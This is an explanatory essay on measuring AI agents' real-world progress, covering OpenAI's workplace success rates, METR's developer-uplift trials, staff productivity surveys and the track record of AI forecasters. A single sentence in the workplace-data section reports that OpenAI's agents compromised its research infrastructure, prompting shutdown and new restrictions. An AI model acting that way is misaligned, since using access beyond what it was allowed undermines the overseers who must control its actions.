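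That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because two adjustable assumptions can fit many pairs of numbers. With these assumptions, the 80% horizon for sound requests alone would also be 53 minutes, while Naam got 16 minutes after allowing for flawed requests. Either he allowed for fewer flawed requests, or agents fail at short tasks more often than the curve predicts. Still, two ordinary causes could account for the success rates on longer tasks.

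### Changes in what people delegate

As agents improve, people may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ in difficulty.

Changes in which tasks people delegate can also make progress look faster than it is. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work: monitoring training runs, with 79% success, and writing code for serving models, with 25%. If monitoring rose from 30% to 50% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 41% to 52% without any change in the model.

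According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned in November that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the improvement since March. OpenAI could measure how much by giving each new model the same sample of old requests. Until it does, Naam's slow growth and OpenAI's fast growth both partly reflect what people chose to delegate.

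### What counts as success

Colleagues may judge work more strictly than an automated grader does, and METR found that AI systems do worse when people grade the whole result. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes seem to finish an assignment but leave mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

But agents can also succeed more easily at work than on a benchmark, because people help them. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. No one corrects an agent halfway through a METR test. The November figures are closer to benchmark conditions because they describe tasks that agents completed on their own.

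OpenAI's claims about its progress depend on what it counts as success. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October its agents completed only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours on their own. Both statements can be true because the definition doesn't require a particular success rate or the ability to work without help. A forecaster who took the announcement to mean that the agents could complete 80% of several-day tasks on their own would be badly wrong.

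### Problems with the workplace data

Naam argues that forecasters should rely on data from real work now that such data exist. The data deserve weight, but they are no more neutral than a benchmark. OpenAI collected its own records, chose the method and decided what to publish. Its sample contains only tasks that people thought worth giving to an agent. OpenAI also left out uncertain outcomes, which may have removed many of the messiest tasks and made the published success rates too high.

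Disruptions at OpenAI could also make the models look weaker than they are. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the system it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions, and in August it limited where staff could run its Astra model. Teams had to reorganise their work. Naam reports slow growth from June to October, and the restrictions may explain some of the slowness. OpenAI's posts don't separate this effect from the effect of changes in the models.

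Workplace data also lag behind the newest models. OpenAI's September post covered success rates only up to July. Infobae notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. The update came out the same day, but its success rates stop in October. Benchmarks can test a new model within days of its release, but people need time to learn which tasks it can handle.

### Choosing evidence for a forecast

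A forecaster predicting next year's benchmark scores should mostly extend the benchmark trend. OpenAI's success rates by length and kind of work are a better starting point for predicting how much routine research AI agents will do unsupervised next spring. The rejections that Kirgis and colleagues reported are more relevant than either to whether agents will soon write research papers that specialists accept, even though there were only two rejections and newer models have come out since.

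Forecasts of how much people will use agents should not depend too heavily on an 80% horizon. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. At a success rate of 46%, trying the agent first saves an average of 0.46 × 180 − 20 ≈ 63 minutes. The saving disappears if checking takes more than 83 minutes, so the time needed to find mistakes matters as much as how often they occur. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, but a researcher who doesn't pay the bill may use agents for tasks that aren't worth the cost.

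Forecasters can also treat the gap as a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index by Naam's rule of thumb. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of that index since August 2025. If workplace results trailed benchmarks by a constant delay, agents at OpenAI would reach an 80% horizon of nine hours in about a year and a half. The 80% horizon has grown slowly since March, which suggests that it will take longer, but the faster growth of the 50% horizon is more consistent with a constant delay.

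An expert's judgement that a task is messy is most useful for adjusting forecasts based on benchmarks, because benchmark designers remove most of the mess. Workplace success rates already reflect an average amount of mess, so lowering a forecast based on them because "real work is messy" counts the same problem twice. For these forecasts, the expert should only judge whether the task is messier than others of its kind.

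A rule can also take account of the kind of work. Success was 79% at monitoring and 25% at writing code for serving models. On the October curve, a task would have to be 39 times as long for success to fall that much, although some of the difference may come from the lengths of the tasks themselves. An expert can add what those categories leave out, for example that a request omits its real purpose or that the test environment has been failing all week. Einhorn's pathologists were better at rating what they saw than at combining it, and researchers may be too. Several researchers could rate the messiness of each request before an agent attempts it, and a formula could then combine their ratings with the task's length and kind. Testing the formula on new requests would show whether the ratings improve the forecasts.

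## Can people judge how much AI speeds up their own work?

Another way to find out how much AI helps at work is to ask the people who use it. Their answers cover weeks of messy work that no benchmark includes. They usually report an uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's or an organisation's output. To estimate it, they have to compare how long a job took with how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody observes.

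METR knows of only one field experiment that checked people's estimates of how much AI sped up their work against measured times for the same people. METR ran it in early 2025 with tools that are now far out of date, so it is better evidence about people's judgement than about current AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. They were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or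 none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

METR also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate predictions of the result.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
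| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. By chance those tasks were also slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty with the equation

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F.

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip assigned the task to allow AI and 0 if not. A task with AI allowed takes exp(β) times as long as an equally difficult one without it. The fitted value of exp(β) was 1.19, so tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed.

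The interval only just excludes zero, so it is modest evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's effect, because even its most favourable end is 22 percentage points away from the time saving they thought they had made.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They knew their projects extremely well, including unwritten rules that the models had no access to. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

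The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, so lack of practice may not explain the slowdown. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including them reduced the average speedup for that experience level to roughly zero.

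### Why experience did not correct the belief

The developers logged their own working times accurately. On the tasks where METR could compare those times with the length of the recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' times and 25% by the recordings. The developers still believed that AI had saved them time, even though their own logs contained evidence of the slowdown.

One reason is that nobody did the same task twice. An average developer had about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks differed greatly in length. Their forecast times without AI had standard deviations of 80 minutes in the first group and 63 in the second. If one developer's tasks varied as much as everyone's together, differences in difficulty alone would typically shift the gap between the two averages by

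√(80² / 8 + 63² / 7) ≈ 37 minutes.

A 19% slowdown adds about 20 minutes to a task of just under two hours. METR could detect it by pooling 16 people's results and adjusting for difficulty, but a developer who relied on impressions had little chance of noticing it. However many hours the developers practised, they did not get the unambiguous feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider a condition for reliable intuition.

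The developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, so it probably helped them in some way other than saving time. People don't always confuse ease with speed, though. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of nearly 3,000 developers at one company, found high satisfaction with AI assistants but relatively modest reported time savings.

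People can also underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelancers did one small, self-contained programming task. Those with Copilot were 56% faster but estimated a gain of about 35%. The 95% interval for the measured gain was 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been right. Either way, a forecaster can't correct self-reports by subtracting 40 points from all of them.

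### How the follow-up experiment broke down

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, as more developers were starting to use AI agents. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in completion time with AI was −18% for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, though it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

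The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept limits on using AI.

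Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. AI saves no time on seven and cuts the other three to one hour each, reducing the total from 50 hours to 38, or by 24%. If she withholds those three tasks, the experiment will find no effect. The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the tasks she submits, but those tasks no longer represent her work as a whole.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when a coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest of these tasks, the ones they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who used agents found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. METR believes that the withheld tasks and missing developers matter most, and that its estimates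 therefore probably understate the speed-up.

Measured times in the first trial showed that the developers were wrong to believe AI had sped them up. In the second trial, the developers' preferences distorted the measurements, and their accounts of what they had withheld were the best evidence of the direction of the error. Their reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it sped them up a lot, because most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down.

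METR is considering a design that assigns each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the experiment would need more people to detect the same effect. Another option is to give everyone fixed tasks, as in the Copilot trial, but these would be less like the work people choose to do.

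### Speed and value

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they rely on people's own estimates, which the first trial showed can be wrong. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

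Gains in speed and gains in value can differ widely because AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of someone who makes a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends 10% of her week on it and AI doesn't help with the rest, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. She can truthfully report a 3.9-fold gain in speed. But without AI she would never have made the website, and it may be worth very little to her employer.

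Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR also examined seven respondents who reported a gain of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. Two had public results that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value.

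METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which could have made them more realistic or too sceptical. METR leans weakly towards thinking it made them more realistic, but it can't rule out that its staff do different work from the other groups.

### Staff surveys at Anthropic

Surveys of AI companies' staff can affect safety decisions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had done too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to settle the question.

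METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises this survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

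Five of the 16 employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50%, four of them given after a follow-up, and one missing answer.

Following up only with people who give high answers can lower a survey's result even if nobody intends it. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But the survey's wording could have had a similar effect, since the table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated research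 during months of public use.

In Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.6, quoted in The Memo's newsletter *Special edition* (2026), staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The estimates may vary partly because staff do different jobs and partly because they have different ideas of what "productivity" means.

Anthropic then reported a fourfold gain for its Claude Mythos Preview model, based on a Slack poll of about 130 staff. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that nobody outside the company can tell what this figure means. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. It could mean that AI is only as useful as having four times as many employees,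 which would help much less because people have to coordinate. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which would count every task that was worth doing only because AI made it quick.

Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the gain on the first definition was about 1.55 times. If it believed the true gain was fourfold, its median forecast for fully automated coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years. Redwood's guess is also expert judgement, with no published measurement behind it, but the argument about definitions doesn't depend on that guess.

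### From more code to faster progress

Instead of asking employees, a forecaster can try to infer uplift from what they produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how much more research this implies. He used a standard economic formula in which output depends on code, C, and on everything else a researcher produces, N:

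Y = C^β × N^(1 − β).

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they produce eight times as much code and nothing else changes, their output increases by a factor of 8^β. A researcher who spent half their working time coding would have an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Each additional unit of code adds less output because the rest of the work doesn't increase with it.

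Kwa's calculation starts from measured code, but it also depends on a judgement about the share of time. He chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. At 30% the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

Whether extra code can substitute for other work matters much less. If it mostly can't, researchers who code faster will move their time to other tasks, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to still produce eight times the code. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about fivefold is enough. Kwa calculates an uplift of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

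The larger doubts are about the code itself. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1. Researchers may also produce code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because AI has made it fun. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the uplift would be 3.2.

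Kwa's central estimate of the uplift was about 2.5, but he notes that others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial, objected to changing one's mind so much because of a single metric. He suggested that the real increase in output could be only about 2.5 times after allowing for wordier and nearly worthless code. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6.

Even a correct figure for individual researchers would overstate how much faster the company progresses. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase because the staff work faster. Redwood's rough formula multiplies the researchers' uplift to the power of 0.55 by the growth in computing power to the power of 0.45. With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77. Redwood also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs instead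 of research, which leaves

(2/3) × 1.77 + 1/3 ≈ 1.5.

By the same calculation, a fourfold uplift makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. These weights are guesses too. Redwood considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and across that range an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic claimed that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the poll measured what Redwood means by uplift, a doubling would take about a fortyfold uplift, which Redwood finds very hard to believe.

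In ordinary software companies, time one person saves can become work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As of May 2026, individual developers' gains had persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A survey of only the people who wrote the code would miss most of this added work.

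### What self-reports are good for

People seem to be better at judging where AI helps than how much. The developers in the 2025 trial were wrong on average, but AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. It slowed them more on tasks where they had forecast smaller savings. A manager could therefore use such forecasts to choose which tasks to try with AI, even if she ignored the estimated hours saved.

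Self-reports can also show how uplift changes over time. METR asked respondents the same question about different dates. They estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. If people always overstate their uplift by the same factor, dividing one answer by another cancels that factor. The first two answers then imply that uplift grew by a factor of 2 / 1.3 ≈ 1.5 in a year, whatever its true level.

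That assumption is doubtful, partly because the respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later. Someone who knows that the tools have improved may remember the old ones as less useful than they seemed at the time. METR wants to survey the same people again, so that it can compare answers given at the time instead of relying on memory, and check how well people forecast their own gains.

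Survey answers can be compared over time only if the wording of the question stays the same. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that reported effects are often positive but depend on how researchers measure and report them. In a single METR survey, respondents gave 3 for speed and 2 or less for value, so a company that switched from asking about value to asking about speed could report a large gain when nothing had changed.

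## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been most accurate?

Most people whose forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked expected slower progress than occurred. AI experts were usually less surprised than superforecasters, though on some questions the difference disappears or reverses, and neither group has clearly been more accurate than a trend line. These forecasts were recorded before anyone knew the outcomes, unlike the developers' beliefs about their own speed.

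### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

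| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability is not by itself a mistake if many other outcomes seemed possible. But all four results were better than the forecasters expected, and experts gave them two to four times the probability that superforecasters did.

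Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In contrast to their AI forecasts, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

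In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the specialists' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Optimism about their own fields would explain both results, even if the AI specialists had no special insight into AI.

### Virology on paper and at the bench

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access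 averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

This mistake affected the participants' estimates of risk too. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By the summer of 2025, the assumption about AI behind the 0.3% estimate had already proved false.

Forecasters made the opposite error when the question moved from a written test to a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to do three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly chose which of them could use language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with what 77 people had predicted:

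| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups of novices were about equal in size, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are far too small to show whether AI helped a little, but they do show that the forecasts were too high, because a 95% interval for four successes among 77 people runs from about 1% to 13%. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest off. Knowing how to culture cells is a different skill from knowing how often beginners fail at it. However, only 17 virologists took part, so the ranking of the forecasters is less certain.

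### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the newsletter publisher AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% said they had some experience in AI, but most of that group had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which made them far more bullish than most AI researchers.

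| | When the survey opened or shortly after | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
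| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmark scores but much less reliable about real-world effects, and suggests that they had better data to extrapolate for benchmarks. On six of the seven questions, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than an assumption of no change. The exception was public concern, which the respondents expected to more than quadruple.

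The difference in accuracy between forecasts of scores and forecasts of effects is smaller than it looks in the table. A percentage cannot rise above 100, so a score forecast has less room to be wrong than a revenue forecast. Converting the percentages to odds removes that limit. The Cybench forecast of 62% is odds of 1.6 to 1 and the actual score of 82% is odds of 4.6 to 1, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8. The OSWorld and SWE-bench forecasts were off by factors of about 1.8 and 1.7, while revenue was 1.9 times as high as forecast. By this standard, only the RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts were close, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and one company's model.

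Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often cited the benchmark's difficulty and did not extrapolate its existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores, since these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench, faulty problems may have kept scores below the forecasts. Epoch AI doubted this because it put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, but a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark's problems. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would have scored about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

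Part of the revenue error came from outdated data. The survey's starting figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the newer figure, their growth rates would have given at most $19.2 billion.

AI Digest also asked respondents how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, where respondents, like the biologists in the earlier study, underestimated how much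 models could help people without expertise.

### Panels of experts and researchers

Surveys that repeat their questions can show whether forecasters learn from mistakes like these. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest such project on AI, in which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since mid-2025. Most of its questions are about later years, but AI systems have already exceeded some of the forecasts.

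In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader of that post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one problem each (7%), and together they had solved three different problems. The jump from 7% to 33% therefore came partly from one model solving problems that earlier models could already solve separately, but the experts' forecast for 2026 was still much too low.

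The panel did even worse at forecasting METR's 80% time horizon. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert forecast that the longest horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

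Superforecasters in that survey expected faster AI progress than experts did. They forecast a horizon of eight hours in 2028, against the experts' 2030, and general AI in 2047 if it comes this century, against the experts' 2050. Among respondents who had answered the same question nine months earlier, superforecasters raised their ratings of AI's impact by 2040 by an average of 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and experts by 0.20. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters also expected AI to beat their benchmark score earlier, in 2028 against the experts' 2030, although several superforecasters thought the test made an early win too easy.

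AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed a much larger group of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences or journals. In December 2024, it received usable answers from 1,580 of them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, lists the median dates at which respondents to successive surveys expected an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people:

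| Survey | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

If such forecasts had no lasting bias, a new survey should move the date later about as often as earlier. The date moved earlier all three times, which would happen by chance one time in eight. This is mild evidence that researchers underestimated the pace of progress each time, though the respondents changed between surveys. Only about 10% of the invited researchers answered in 2024. Staff at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for researchers to invite.

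The wording of the AI Impacts survey affects its forecasts more than another year of AI progress does. In 2024, the median forecast for when machines could automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. An expert survey this sensitive to wording is a poor guide to dates, however many experts it includes.

The December 2024 survey's forecasts of single milestones are easier to check. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median researcher surveyed did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to validate it, but if it holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

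### AI 2027, Todd's ranking and the company leaders

Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a rapid path to superhuman AI and includes many numerical predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something the scenario expected to take a year would take about 18 months. In July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis.

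The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the actual score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that OpenAI's value would reach $500 billion four months earlier than it did.

Other parts of the grade depend on the graders' choices. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the overall pace from roughly 65% to 75%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the authors' published graph, which contained an error. They marked the scenario as behind on how much AI speeds up research, mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. No measurement has yet settled how large the speed-up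 is. It is reassuring that they published unfavourable grades, but other people should repeat the exercise.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared these groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI progress, AI experts as better but still too slow, and company leaders as slightly too optimistic. He considers *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Todd also assesses the five formal forecasts he made for the expert panel, and says three remain within his stated ranges and the other two were much too slow.

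One of those misses was on FrontierMath. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 94% exaggerates his error because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. On the version he was forecasting, faulty problems might have limited even a perfect mathematician to a score of around two thirds. But AI had passed 32% before the corrections, so he still underestimated progress, even though he was more bullish than most of the panel.

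He did much better on METR's 80% horizon. Most panellists expected about three hours by the end of 2026, while he forecast six, with a range of roughly five to nine. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Todd's assessment of company leaders is the hardest part of his ranking to check. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months happened in six to 18. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by an anonymous website called the AI Forecast Ledger, counts only one of five settled public predictions as correct. Those it marks wrong include predictions about 2025 by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The two assessments partly agree, because the ledger marks a prediction wrong if it comes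 true a year late, while Todd's standard treats it as nearly right. The ledger also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be typical.

Often there is no clear way to tell whether a forecast was right. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting AI by 2026 or 2027 that is "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Reasonable people could look at the same model in December 2027 and disagree about whether he was right. *2025 in AI predictions* collects similar statements, including the physicist Anthony Aguirre's claim that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. These statements also include no probabilities, so they couldn't be given Brier scores even if the outcomes were clear.

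A single bold prediction that comes true is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because with enough public figures making predictions, somebody will be right about nearly anything. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given a major result of this kind only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Schmidt's success would be stronger evidence of skill if he had also published a list of comparable predictions.

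### Trend lines as competitors

The organisers of the 2022 tournament compared its forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

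The rules had an advantage because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very poorly for AI benchmarks. The tournament supports using the trend line as a standard for human forecasters to beat, but it doesn't show how well a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold medal.

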